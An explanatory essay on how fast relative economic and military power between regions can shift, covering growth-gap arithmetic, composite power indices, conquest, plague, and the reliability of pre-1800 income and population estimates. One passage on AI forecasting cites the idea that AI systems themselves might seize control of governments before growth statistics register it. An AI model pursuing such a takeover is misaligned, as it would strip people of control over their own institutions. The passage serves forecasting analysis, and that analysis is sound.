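# How fast relative power between regions can shift: growth gaps, conquests and the evidence of history

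## What is a relative power advantage, and how is it measured?

A relative power advantage is the amount by which one group's economic or military capacity exceeds another's. The groups may be states, empires, trading companies or whole regions. Economic historians and scholars of international relations study how such advantages arise and disappear, using cases such as the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century and the Spanish destruction of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth. They also study the period after about 1800, when north-western Europe, and later North America, became far richer than Asia. This happened alongside industrialisation, the shift to machine production and fossil energy that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century. In the twentieth century several Asian countries, Japan among the earliest, closed much of the gap.

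### Ratios and shares

An advantage can be expressed as a ratio between two parties, such as one country having eight times the output of another. It can also be expressed as one party's share of a whole, such as a country producing a quarter of world output.

Suppose two regions, North and South, each produce 100 units of goods in some year, and fifty years later North produces 150 and South 300. People in North may well live better than their grandparents did, and North could probably field a bigger army than before, but it has lost ground relative to South. The ratio of their outputs has gone from 1:1 to 1:2, and North's share of their combined output has fallen from a half to a third. If a third region, East, grew from 100 units to 550 over the same period, South would still produce twice as much as North, but its share of the three regions' total output would have fallen from 33% to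 30%. Whether South's gain on North or its loss of overall share matters depends on whom South expects to fight or bargain with.

A country can gain relative power without becoming more powerful itself. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores states every year in its Asia Power Index. The institute's *China* (2026) reports that China's score was 73.6, a tenth of a point lower than the year before, but that its gap with the United States was the narrowest since the index began in 2018 because the American position had worsened.

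Very large advantages look deceptively similar when expressed as shares, because a share cannot exceed 100%, while a ratio has no upper limit. A country that goes from 90% to 99% of world output gains nine percentage points, but the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rises from 9:1 to 99:1.

### Economic capacity, military capacity, and turning one into the other

Economic capacity begins with population, which supplies workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP per head is GDP divided by population, and it gives a rough idea of how productive people are and how far above subsistence they live. Because GDP is population times GDP per head, an empire of poor farmers and a small manufacturing country can have the same GDP.

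Comparisons between countries need a common unit. Market exchange rates understate what people in poor countries produce and consume, because a haircut or a bag of rice costs much less there than in a rich country. Economists therefore convert at purchasing power parity, the rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same in both places. They express the result in international dollars, a unit that adjusts incomes for differences in prices between places and dates.

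Which of two economies ranks as larger can depend on the unit of measurement. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of scholars' reviews of a book on American power, notes that the International Monetary Fund announced in 2014 that China's GDP had passed that of the United States at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates it had not, though many analysts expected it to within a few years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, still ranked the United States as the largest economy, with about a quarter of world output. Purchasing power parity better measures what a government can buy at home, such as soldiers' labour, food and locally built ships, while market rates better measure what it can buy abroad.

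Military capacity consists of troops, weapons and ships, the training and supply that keep them going, and the means of getting them to the fighting. It depends only loosely on economic capacity, because states differ enormously in how well they turn output into force. A government that collects 2% of an economy of 1,000 has 20 to spend, while one that collects 10% of an economy of 300 has 30. If the state with the smaller economy also has better credit, administration and drill, it may be the stronger power by a wide margin. Britain, for example, defeated Qing China in the war of 1839–42, although China had many times Britain's population.

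Some scholars doubt that anyone can quantify power. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, defines power as a capacity to prevail that exists only in a relationship between particular actors with particular aims. Forgetting this can lead people to confuse power with resources such as money and guns, which do nothing by themselves and whose effects depend on the setting. It can also lead them to confuse power with success. The United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, but few people conclude that it was the weaker party. For Kitchen, a single, abstract total of national power "makes little or no sense".

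This is a serious objection to league tables of states. It is much weaker against narrower claims, such as that one country smelted five times as much iron as another, and Kitchen accepts that statistics can accurately describe specific capabilities. The warning about success matters more for history, because conquests are outcomes. A small army's overthrow of an empire does not prove that its side had the greater capacity beforehand, since luck, allies or a civil war among the enemy can produce the same result.

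### What the main yardsticks count and what they leave out

Total GDP is the most common proxy for national power, but it is a poor guide to what a state has left over, because it includes even the rice that farmers grow and eat themselves. It also changes when statisticians revise their methods. In 2014, as Kitchen notes, Nigeria rebased its GDP, meaning that it updated the benchmark from which it estimates the size of the economy. The total rose by 89%, but the country was no stronger. Estimates for the centuries before governments kept national accounts are far less reliable than modern figures.

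GDP per head has the opposite problem. It measures output per person but doesn't reflect population size, so a rich city-state can top the ranking and still be unable to defend itself against a large neighbour with a middling income.

Military spending seems more directly relevant, but it measures inputs rather than military strength. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise it without adding usable weapons, and a year's budget leaves out ships and guns bought in earlier years.

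Political scientists who study war have mostly used a composite measure of power. The Correlates of War project, which compiles data on states and their conflicts, publishes one called the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. It uses six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production and energy use (both as measures of industry), military personnel, and military spending. For each year, the project calculates each state's share of the total for all states on each component, then averages the six shares. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that a single state held the entire total of every component. According to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the manual page of a software package for conflict data, the United States had the highest score in 1945,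 when much of European and Japanese industry was in ruins.

Equal weights for six unlike things can hide a great deal. Here are two invented states, with their shares of the world total:

| Component | Farming empire | Industrial state |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 30% | 3% |
| Urban population | 20% | 8% |
| Military personnel | 25% | 5% |
| Military expenditure | 10% | 24% |
| Iron and steel production | 2% | 25% |
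| Energy consumption | 3% | 25% |
| Average of the six (CINC score) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores are identical, but hardly anyone choosing an ally in 1850 would have been indifferent between the two. The index counts a conscript with a pike the same as a trained gunner, and it doesn't measure the quality of weapons, science, or how well a government collects its taxes. A single wrong entry can also change a score a lot. The project had recorded Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15,200 thousand instead of 1,004 thousand, and correcting that one value, out of some 72,000 in the dataset, lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Correlates of War warns that each component has peculiarities that limit comparison over time, and it urges caution in using the raw figures as a time series. This matters here because measuring how fast power shifts requires comparing it over time.

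Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading because they count a country's assets but ignore its liabilities. He proposes measuring net resources instead, which are what remains after subtracting what a country spends on running itself, especially on feeding and policing its population. A large, poor population increases GDP but consumes most of what it produces.

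Suppose Country L has 100 million people who produce $2,000 each, for a GDP of $200 billion, and Country S has 20 million people who produce $8,000 each, for a GDP of $160 billion. L has the bigger economy, but if keeping a person fed and public order intact costs $1,500 a year, L has $50 billion left over and S has $130 billion. S can therefore put more than twice as much into ships, soldiers or factories.

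The weak point of this calculation is the $1,500 cost. If the true cost is $1,000, S's advantage falls to 1.4 to 1; if it is $1,900, the advantage rises to 12 to 1. Few states have left accounts that could settle the figure, and Beckley uses a stand-in, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which gives S a lead of 3.2 to 1. The stand-in is easy to calculate and accounts for both size and wealth, but it is a rule of thumb, and it doubles any errors in the GDP figures because GDP enters twice. Net resources also cannot fully explain conquest, since the Mongols conquered China despite being fewer and poorer than the Chinese.

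The choice between these measures affects when one country appears to overtake another. China's total GDP at purchasing power parity passed that of the United States in 2014, but Beckley argues that China looks weaker once its liabilities are subtracted. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) builds another composite measure and projects it under 29 scenarios with International Futures, a long-range forecasting model. China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. The date of the crossing therefore varies by about three decades depending on the measure, even though these two countries have better statistics than were available in any earlier century. A claim about how quickly power shifted means little unless it specifies which capacity shifted.

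### How an advantage changes

The most familiar cause of shifts in relative power is a difference in growth rates. If two economies grow at the same yearly rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The United States has roughly eight times Britain's GDP, and Forethought points out that it would still have eight times as much after a century of equal growth.

A group grows by takeover when it gains people, land or revenue by seizing them rather than by producing more. Seizing them from a rival changes both sides of the ratio, because the rival loses what the group gains. If two powers start at 100 each and one seizes 20 from the other, it leads 120 to 80, or 1.5 to 1. To reach that lead through production alone, with its rival standing still, it would have to grow by half, which takes about twenty years at 2% a year. A successful campaign might take one or two years. In practice the gain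 is smaller than this, because wars destroy some of what the victor meant to take and garrisons cost money.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who have it to those who do not, by trade, copying, migration or spying. It usually erodes a lead, because a follower can copy in a few years what took the leader decades to work out. This is why countries behind the frontier, such as Japan and later China, could grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Diffusion can also put the follower ahead. Europeans learned of gunpowder, a Chinese invention, from Asia and came back some centuries later with better guns.

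### Why the question has come up again

AI forecasters have turned to this history because they disagree about whether AI could shift power between countries, or away from humans altogether, within a few years. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically useful mental work at least as well as people. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination".

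Forethought, reasoning from differences in growth, notes that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise from leading in AI would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. (The comparison has to use the ratio to the rest of the world, because eight times a 25% share would be 200%. The United States now stands at 25 to 75, and eight times that is 200 to 75, or 73% of the total.) Forethought argues that a country with more than half of world GDP might outgrow everyone else combined, though probably only if it made a large and deliberate effort to stop diffusion. It calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

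Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, focuses on takeover instead. He notes that by 1700 Europeans already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. Anyone watching world GDP would have missed this, because growth did not pick up markedly until around 1850. He suggests that AI developers, or AI systems themselves, might likewise gain control before growth statistics showed anything unusual, since taking over a government can be quicker than building factories. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he overstates European control in 1700. Native peoples still held most of the North American interior, and in the East Indies the Dutch company governed mainly ports and spice islands. But conquest did come before industrial growth at least in Mexico and Peru, which Spain had conquered more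 than two centuries before the first steam-powered cotton mill.

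## How much faster must one region grow to open a large gap?

Growth usually opens gaps slowly. If two regions start at equal size and one grows a tenth of a percentage point a year faster, the faster-growing region will take nearly seven centuries to become twice as large as the other.

An economy of size A that grows at a steady rate a has size A·e^(at) after t years, where e is about 2.718. A second economy, of size B, that grows at rate b has size B·e^(bt). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between them:

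R(t) = R(0)·e^(gap·t)

Here R(0) is the starting ratio, A/B, and the gap is a − b, the difference between the two growth rates (1 percentage point is 0.01). To find how long the ratio takes to grow by some factor F, divide the natural logarithm of F by the gap. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.693 and that of 10 is about 2.303, so two regions that start level will reach these ratios after the following times:

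| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years to a twofold gap | Years to a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 693 | 2,303 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 461 |
| 1 | 69 | 230 |
| 2 | 35 | 115 |
| 10 | 7 | 23 |

How fast a gap opens depends only on the difference between the two growth rates. A country growing at 10% pulls away from one growing at 8% as fast as a country growing at 3% pulls away from one growing at 1%. Knowing that one region grew "twice as fast" as another therefore tells us very little about how quickly the gap widened. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long world output took to double at different times. The doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years, so output grew roughly 0.12% a year. In a world growing that slowly, a region could grow twice as fast as everyone else and still need about six centuries to double its relative size.

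The table is for regions that start level. A region that starts behind must first catch up. Britain, with an eighth of American output, would catch up in 104 years if it grew 2 percentage points faster every year, or in 21 years if it grew 10 points faster.

The growth gap also has to last. If a region grows 1 percentage point a year faster than its neighbour for forty years, it gains about 50% on that neighbour, but forty years of the reverse would wipe out the gain. Over a long period, the result depends on the average gap, and a few decades of very fast growth can do little to change an average over five centuries. Some of the gap may come from population growth. A region's total output grows at roughly the sum of its population growth and its growth in GDP per head, so a region can outgrow another by half a point a year by settling new farmland, even if its people stay as poor as before.

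### A small region that grows quickly

A region that produces 1% of world output and grows 1.9 points faster than everyone else would take about 126 years to reach 10% of world output and about 242 years to reach half. Since a share cannot pass 100%, the calculation uses the ratio of the region's output to the rest of the world's. That ratio starts at 1 to 99 and must rise 11-fold, to 1 to 9, for the region to reach 10%. Dividing the natural logarithm of 11 by 0.019 gives the 126 years. Reaching half requires a 99-fold rise.

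The effect on world totals is odd. Say that the region grows at 2% a year and the rest of the world at 0.1%, and that neither rate ever changes:

| Year | Region's share of world output | World output (start = 100) | World growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.12% |
| 126 | 10% | 125 | 0.29% |
| 242 | 50% | 250 | 1.05% |
| 357 | 90% | 1,400 | 1.81% |

For more than a century world output rises by only a quarter, even though the region's position relative to everyone else improves elevenfold. World output then doubles in the next 116 years and rises more than fivefold in the 115 after that. No event in the second or third century caused this acceleration, though someone who had only the world totals would probably look for one. World growth is an average of the region's growth rate and everyone else's, weighted by each side's share of output, so it sped up as the faster-growing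 region's share rose.

In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a forum post about growth before the modern era, Christiano guessed that apparent breaks in world history come from a smaller group growing much faster than the world as a whole. By the time the group makes up a large part of the world, it is growing much faster than the world used to, so world growth seems to jump. He thought that a highly automated part of the economy might one day have the same effect.

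The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that history went this way. World output could have followed a similar curve if every region had sped up at once around 1800, and only regional figures could distinguish the two cases. The example also depends on the rest of the world learning nothing from the fast region for 357 years. If everyone else had copied its methods in year 126 and also begun to grow at 2%, world growth would have jumped to 2% immediately and the region's share would have stayed at 10%. So a sharp acceleration in world output doesn't imply that any region is growing faster than the others, and a region can get far ahead before the acceleration becomes visible.

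### When bigger economies grow faster

The discussion so far has assumed steady growth rates. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so a larger economy pulls further ahead of a smaller one even if the same rule relates size to growth in both.

The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to size. An economy of size Y grows at the rate kY, where k is a constant, so it adds kY² to its output each year. Solving that equation gives the formula that Forethought uses for its projections of rival countries:

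Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting size. As t increases, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero, and output shoots upwards.

In one example, two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and k is 0.02. The larger initially grows at 4% and the smaller at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rate of larger | Growth rate of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4% | 2% |
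| 10 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 100% | 3.8% |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would still be 2. If they had kept their initial gap of 2 points, it would have reached only 3.2 by year 24. Most of the widening comes from the gap itself getting wider. The smaller economy hasn't suffered any setback. It has nearly doubled, its growth is faster than it has ever been, and it is falling behind at a ruinous rate. (It remains exactly 25 years behind the larger economy throughout, since it reaches size 2 in year 25.)

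In year 25 the formula makes the larger economy infinitely large. Nobody expects that to happen, but Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* why such a model can still be useful. He is writing about AI systems that improve AI systems, but he starts from the standard equation in growth economics, in which the yearly increase is proportional to size raised to a power r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and size reaches infinity at a finite date, so something the equation leaves out must take over before then. Exponential models also break down eventually, as when bacteria multiply until they run out of food. A hyperbolic model may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of sizes, because growth is so fast near the end.

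Growth can also accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, an economy's growth rate rises with the logarithm of its size, so every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points to the growth rate. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential. If the leader again starts at twice the size of its rival and initially grows 2 points faster, the ratio between them reaches 26 after 128 years with a constant gap, about 54 years under Ord's intermediate rule and 24 years under the hyperbolic rule. How fast a lead widens therefore depends heavily on how strongly size feeds back into growth, not just on whether growth is accelerating.

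In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), their curve did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but population began to fall behind it around 1993, partly because birth rates had dropped. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that the economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mathematics was fine, but that von Foerster mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a universal law.

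World output has a similar record. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that growth had been roughly proportional to the size of the world's population at the time. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes an economy that has on average doubled faster as it got bigger. On Christiano's list the doubling times fall from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100, 40 and then 15 for the doubling that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that growth fell well behind the hyperbolic trend during the twentieth century.

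Garfinkel doubts that growth followed a long hyperbolic trend. He found very little support for one in the data before the industrial revolution, and he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth fits at least as well. Christiano replied that a smooth but noisy acceleration is the simpler hypothesis and fits the centuries after 1500 better than a few separate eras of steady growth. They largely agree that the early data are too poor to settle the question.

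Both of them are arguing about the whole world, however, and a rule that holds for the world may not hold for each country. If every country had followed the same hyperbola, the largest economies of 1700, such as China and India, would have pulled away from Britain, but Britain pulled away from them instead. Garfinkel also points out that modern growth rates vary enormously between states and that population size explains little of the variation. One reason may be diffusion, which lets a small country draw on discoveries made in large ones. Forethought applies the hyperbola to individual countries in its projections because it thinks AGI could let each of them turn output directly into more labour. That is a conjecture about the future, and the history of individual countries gives it little support.

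### Conquest, plague and collapse

The formulas above don't apply to growth by takeover. Imagine three kingdoms, each with a yearly revenue of 10. One defeats a neighbour in a single campaign and starts collecting its taxes. The victor now has 20, and its ratio to the third kingdom has gone from 1 to 2, though the land produces no more than before. Reaching that ratio through faster growth would have taken 35 years at a gap of 2 points, or 693 years at a gap of 0.1. Even if the fighting ruins 30% of the captured revenue and garrisons use up another 20%, the victor ends up with 15. Growing to that level would have taken about twenty years at a 2-point gap, or four centuries at 0.1.

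A conqueror's gain depends on the wealth of its victim, so a poor group can rise very far. A kingdom with a revenue of 10 that seizes an empire with a revenue of 200 increases its resources 21-fold. If it instead grew 2 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, it would need about 150 years to make the same relative gain. Each conquest can also provide the means for the next, since the victor may be able to recruit the defeated army and tax collectors.

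Unlike growth, takeover adds nothing to the world's total output and usually reduces it, so it must stop when there is nobody left to conquer. It is also easier to reverse, because a province that revolts takes its revenue with it, and an empire that doubled in one campaign can lose all those gains in another.

Land or resources that nobody yet controls are a slightly different case, because claiming them takes nothing from a rival. A region then gains relative power only if it claims a larger share of them than it already has of world output. Forethought points out that if a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar energy in space, its share would not grow.

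A ratio can also move because one side shrinks. Suppose two regions each produce 100, and an epidemic kills a third of the people in one. If that region's output also falls by a third, the other leads by 1.5 to 1 without having grown. With a growth gap of 0.1 percentage points a year, that lead would have taken 405 years to build.

In a farming economy, output would probably fall by less than population, because the survivors can abandon the worst land and work the best. Suppose a region loses a third of its people and a quarter of its output. A neighbour that previously had equal output now leads by 1.33 to 1, but the smaller population's GDP per head has risen by 12.5%. English wages rose in the century after the Black Death of 1348–49 for much the same reason, though the kingdom had far fewer people to tax or recruit as soldiers.

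Political collapse can shift relative power even faster. If a civil war stops a government from collecting taxes, its revenue may fall from 100 to 20 within a few years while most of its farmers go on farming. A neighbour with a steady revenue of 100 would go from parity to a fivefold advantage, even if neither region's GDP changed much. The advantage may not last, since a new dynasty can restore the tax system. Populations can also recover. After the epidemic that killed a third of the people, half a point of extra population growth would restore the numbers in about 80 years. But if a neighbour invades before then, the loss of power can become permanent.

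These changes multiply. Suppose that over fifty years one state grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than its rival and doubles its resources by conquest, while an epidemic cuts the rival's resources by a third. The growth gap raises the ratio of the state's resources to its rival's by a factor of 1.05, the conquest by 2 and the epidemic by 1.5, so the ratio ends up 3.15 times as high as it began. A historian who knew only the first and last ratios and assumed steady growth in between would calculate a growth gap of 2.3 points a year, 23 times the real one.

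## How far can estimates of income and population before 1800 be trusted?

The historian in the last example had the first and last ratios right, but for most pairs of regions before 1800 nobody has even those. Few governments counted their people and almost none tried to measure income, so modern scholars estimate both from whatever prices, wages, tax lists and ruins survive.

The best-known collection of such estimates is the Maddison Project. Angus Maddison, a British economist who died in 2010, extended GDP figures back to 1820, then to the year 1000 and finally to year 1. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre now updates his figures, and its *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) covers 169 countries. Many of the familiar graphs in which income barely moves for two thousand years and then shoots up use the project's figures.

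### One number traced to its source

The database puts GDP per head in year 1 at $1,407 in Roman Italy, $1,275 in Greece and $1,116 in Egypt, in 2011 international dollars. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that every figure for that year comes from a single article about the middle of the second century. That article, *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income in the Roman Empire* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009), estimates that the empire produced the equivalent of about 680 kg of wheat per head a year.

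One estimate of Roman GDP per head starts from the cheapest basket of food, clothing, fuel and shelter that could keep a family alive in Roman Egypt. The basket cost the equivalent of 335 kg of wheat per person a year, or 390 kg with some tax and investment added. The estimate assumes that a landless labourer's family lived 30% above bare subsistence, which gives 436 kg per person. In six later economies, among them Byzantium around 1000, India around 1750 and China in 1880, income per head in such families was typically 0.64 of GDP per head. Dividing 436 by 0.64 gives 681 kg. Maddison valued subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 dollars, so if 390 kg is worth $400, 680 kg is worth about $700.

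Roman evidence has almost no effect on that last figure of about $700. The 680 kg and the 390 kg both come from the same Egyptian basket, so the basket cancels out when one is divided by the other. If it had cost a fifth more, the result would still be close to $700. The figure depends instead on the ratio of labourers' income to GDP per head in six other societies, an assumed margin of 30% and a convention about what subsistence is worth. Changing the convention to $350 lowers the result to about $610. The ratio ranged from 0.5 to 0.76 across the six societies, which would put Roman income anywhere from $590 to $890.

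Scheidel and Friesen also made estimates that use more Roman data. Adding up likely spending gave 620 kg a head. Adding up incomes gave 490 to 600 kg, which they consider a little too low because it leaves out craftsmen and merchants. The evidence for these sums is thin. The wages of unskilled workers come from three sources: Egyptian papyri from the first and second centuries, more papyri from the third, and an edict of 301 in which the emperor Diocletian capped prices and wages. They imply daily wages of 3.7, 3.8 and 3.6 kg of wheat. The agreement is encouraging, but Scheidel and Friesen reject the edict as a guide to living costs, because its prices imply a subsistence income too small to live on.

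Egypt is the only Roman province with a proper series of wheat prices. Elsewhere there are a few prices from Sicily, Pompeii and a town in Asia Minor, and a remark by the historian Tacitus that Nero cut the price in Rome to 3 sesterces per modius (about 6.5 kg) after the great fire of 64. Several scholars, including Maddison, applied Nero's emergency price, or one very near it, to the whole empire. Before Scheidel and Friesen wrote, estimates of GDP per head by these scholars and others ranged from 491 to 843 kg of wheat.

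Scheidel and Friesen describe their work as "controlled conjecture". They constrain their estimate partly by assuming that average Roman income was lower than Dutch income in 1600 or English income in 1700. They defend this assumption well. The Dutch burned peat on a large scale, were unusually literate and had fewer than half their people in farming, none of which was true of the Roman Empire. But anyone who cites their $700 estimate to prove that Rome was poorer than seventeenth-century Holland is partly repeating that assumption.

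In *Roman economic performance and inequality* (Scheidel, 2022), Scheidel admits that multiplying one rough guess by another compounds the error, and that the 2009 article should have made this clear. He therefore ran a simulation with a population of 60 to 90 million and a GDP per head of $1,125 to $1,700 in 2011 dollars. In 95% of the runs, total output was between $81 billion and $122 billion. This presents the estimate more honestly, but Scheidel chose the limits by comparing Rome with later societies, and the simulation does not test whether they are right. Even within those limits, the highest GDP per head is 1.5 times the lowest.

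### Maddison's critics and defenders

The economic historian Gregory Clark attacked Maddison's whole project in his 2009 review of *Contours of the World Economy, 1-2030 AD*, Maddison's last major book. Asterisk quotes him calling the figures before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". In particular, he argued that the medieval incomes were far too low. Unskilled English labourers in the 1440s earned several times what they needed to subsist, which is hard to reconcile with Maddison's estimate that the average English income was close to subsistence.

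Persson (2008) complained in *The Malthus delusion* that Clark had dismissed Maddison's figures because they conflicted with the logic of Clark's own book, in which population growth cancels every gain in income until about 1800. Persson had a point about Clark's motives, but the English wages were still evidence. In 2015 the Maddison Project replaced Maddison's numbers for Britain with new estimates by Stephen Broadberry and co-authors.

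The replacement altered growth as well as levels. Maddison had English GDP per head rising from $714 in 1500 to $974 in 1600, in 1990 dollars, which is 0.31% a year. In the more recent figures that Scheidel cites, British income hovers around $1,700, in 2011 dollars, through the sixteenth century and the first half of the seventeenth. So a century of growth more or less vanished. England in 1500 also went from rough parity with the Roman Empire to being about a third richer, although nobody had found any new Roman evidence. (Some of that shift may come from the change of price base rather than from the English sources.)

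Some of the Maddison Project's early figures are more reliable than others. Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who lead the update, sort them into four grades. The best are official statistics, followed by reconstructions that use roughly the official methods and plenty of data, then estimates from indirect evidence, and finally what they call "guess estimates". The economic historian Emanuele Felice describes these grades in an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the latest edition has estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the industrial revolution. Nothing comparable exists for most of the other 156 countries. *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2014) reports that new research led to a reassessment of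 western European incomes but confirmed Maddison's levels for Asia, though scholars still dispute Chinese GDP.

Defenders of the project argue that giving a rough number forces its author to state assumptions that others can attack. Scheidel adds that people who avoid numbers usually fall back on words like "prosperous" and "significant", which are guesses too, and that admirers of Greece and Rome have more often exaggerated ancient living standards than understated them. The English case supports the defenders, up to a point. Clark could say exactly what was wrong because Maddison had published a figure that the wages contradicted, and a better figure eventually replaced it. But someone who downloads $1,407 from a spreadsheet gets the number without its assumptions, and the four digits make it look like a measurement.

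The archaeologist Kim Bowes raises a harder objection, which Scheidel reports and responds to. She argues that separate estimates of Roman output and consumption agree because they are not really independent. The calculations above partly support her, since several of them rely on the same Egyptian basket or on similar comparisons with later societies.

### What can a Roman buy in 2011?

Even with perfect records, incomes before 1800 would be hard to express in modern dollars. An income of $1,407 in 2011 international dollars is supposed to match what $1,407 bought in the United States in 2011, but most of those goods did not exist in year 1. Comparisons between rich and poor countries today have a milder version of this problem, because an American household and a Malawian one buy very different things. The economists Angus Deaton and Alan Heston wrote in 2010 that parts of such comparisons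 were close to impossible in theory, so better data would not help.

Economists who study long periods usually take a country's income in a recent benchmark year and project it backwards using estimates of the country's growth. Bolt and van Zanden, in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, treat the choice of benchmark as vital to the whole database. According to Asterisk, they also assume that each country's price structure stays fixed over time. Errors in the growth estimates compound, so if a country's estimated growth is wrong by 0.1 percentage points a year, its income projected from 2011 back to 1500 will be wrong by a factor of about 1.7.

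The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly the assumption of fixed prices can fail in his history of the price of light. Light is a convenient case because its quality is easy to measure, in lumen-hours, the amount of light given off over time. Nordhaus bought an antique Roman oil lamp and burned sesame oil in it. The lamp gave 17.5 lumen-hours for each 1,000 British thermal units of fuel energy. A tallow candle of 1800 gave 22, so 1,800 years had brought an improvement of about a quarter. A fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 20,011. Nordhaus then worked out how long an average worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours:

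| Year | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| 1800 | 5.4 |
| 1890 | 0.133 |
| 1992 | 0.00012 |

An hour's work came to buy 45,000 times as much light. On the usual measure, American real wages rose only about 13-fold over the same period, because conventional price indexes largely miss improvements of this kind. Nordhaus estimated that correcting for this would raise the increase to about 40-fold if relatively few goods had improved as light did, and to about 190-fold if many had.

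The correction for quality improvements can't simply be extended into the past. If today's incomes are right and growth was that much faster, people in 1800 must have lived on a small fraction of what a person needs to survive. The alternative is to accept the old incomes and conclude that people today are many times richer than GDP figures indicate. Either way, a statement such as "the Romans were as rich as Malawians" depends heavily on which goods the comparison includes. World growth series have the same problem. For example, AI Impacts based its analysis of the hyperbolic trend on a version of the economist Bradford DeLong's world GDP estimates that leaves out quality improvements.

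Changes in the price of light distort estimates of relative power less, because these usually compare regions at the same date. In 1500 Chinese and English families both lit their homes with small flames. They bought different grains, and families in colder climates needed more fuel, but the differences were not thousandfold. The price of light matters more after industrialisation, when one region had electric lighting and another did not. Measured GDP then probably understates the gap between them.

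### Population

Population matters at least as much as income per person for total output. Estimating it doesn't require prices, but it is still uncertain because there were no modern censuses before about 1800, and in much of the world there were none until the twentieth century. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a blog post by an ancient historian, notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty. Milanovic's *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region, c. 14–700* (2019) reports that Maddison used a Roman population of 44 million in the year 14, below the usual 50 to 60 million. Scheidel and Friesen estimated 70 million by the mid-second century.

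World totals for earlier periods are even less reliable. Kremer found that growth had been proportional to the size of the world's population, but Garfinkel reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the estimates Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

Some population series also appear to show growth that their compilers assumed. Book and Sword says that McEvedy and Jones, whose 1978 atlas of world population many economists still use, tended to assume that population should rise exponentially and chose their figures accordingly. Guido Alfani and Cormac Ó Gráda, in a study of European famines, filled every gap between observations by assuming steady exponential growth, and called this the standard procedure. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but the filled-in years can't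 then be used as evidence that population grew exponentially.

Paul Christiano accepted much of Garfinkel's criticism, and agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show whether growth had accelerated before modern times. He reasoned that if population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase. Nobody thinks that happened, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for year 0 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is quite plausible without any acceleration. Christiano thought an error of 50% in the starting figure could be enough to remove the evidence for acceleration.

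He did not think this did much harm to the case for smooth acceleration. Discarding the data for AD 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for it, but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, and he thought the remaining figures, from after 1500, supported his view. Garfinkel answered that even these are guesses for most of the world. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. He also suspected that the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes caused much of the increase after 1500, which would make it a one-off event rather than part of a trend.

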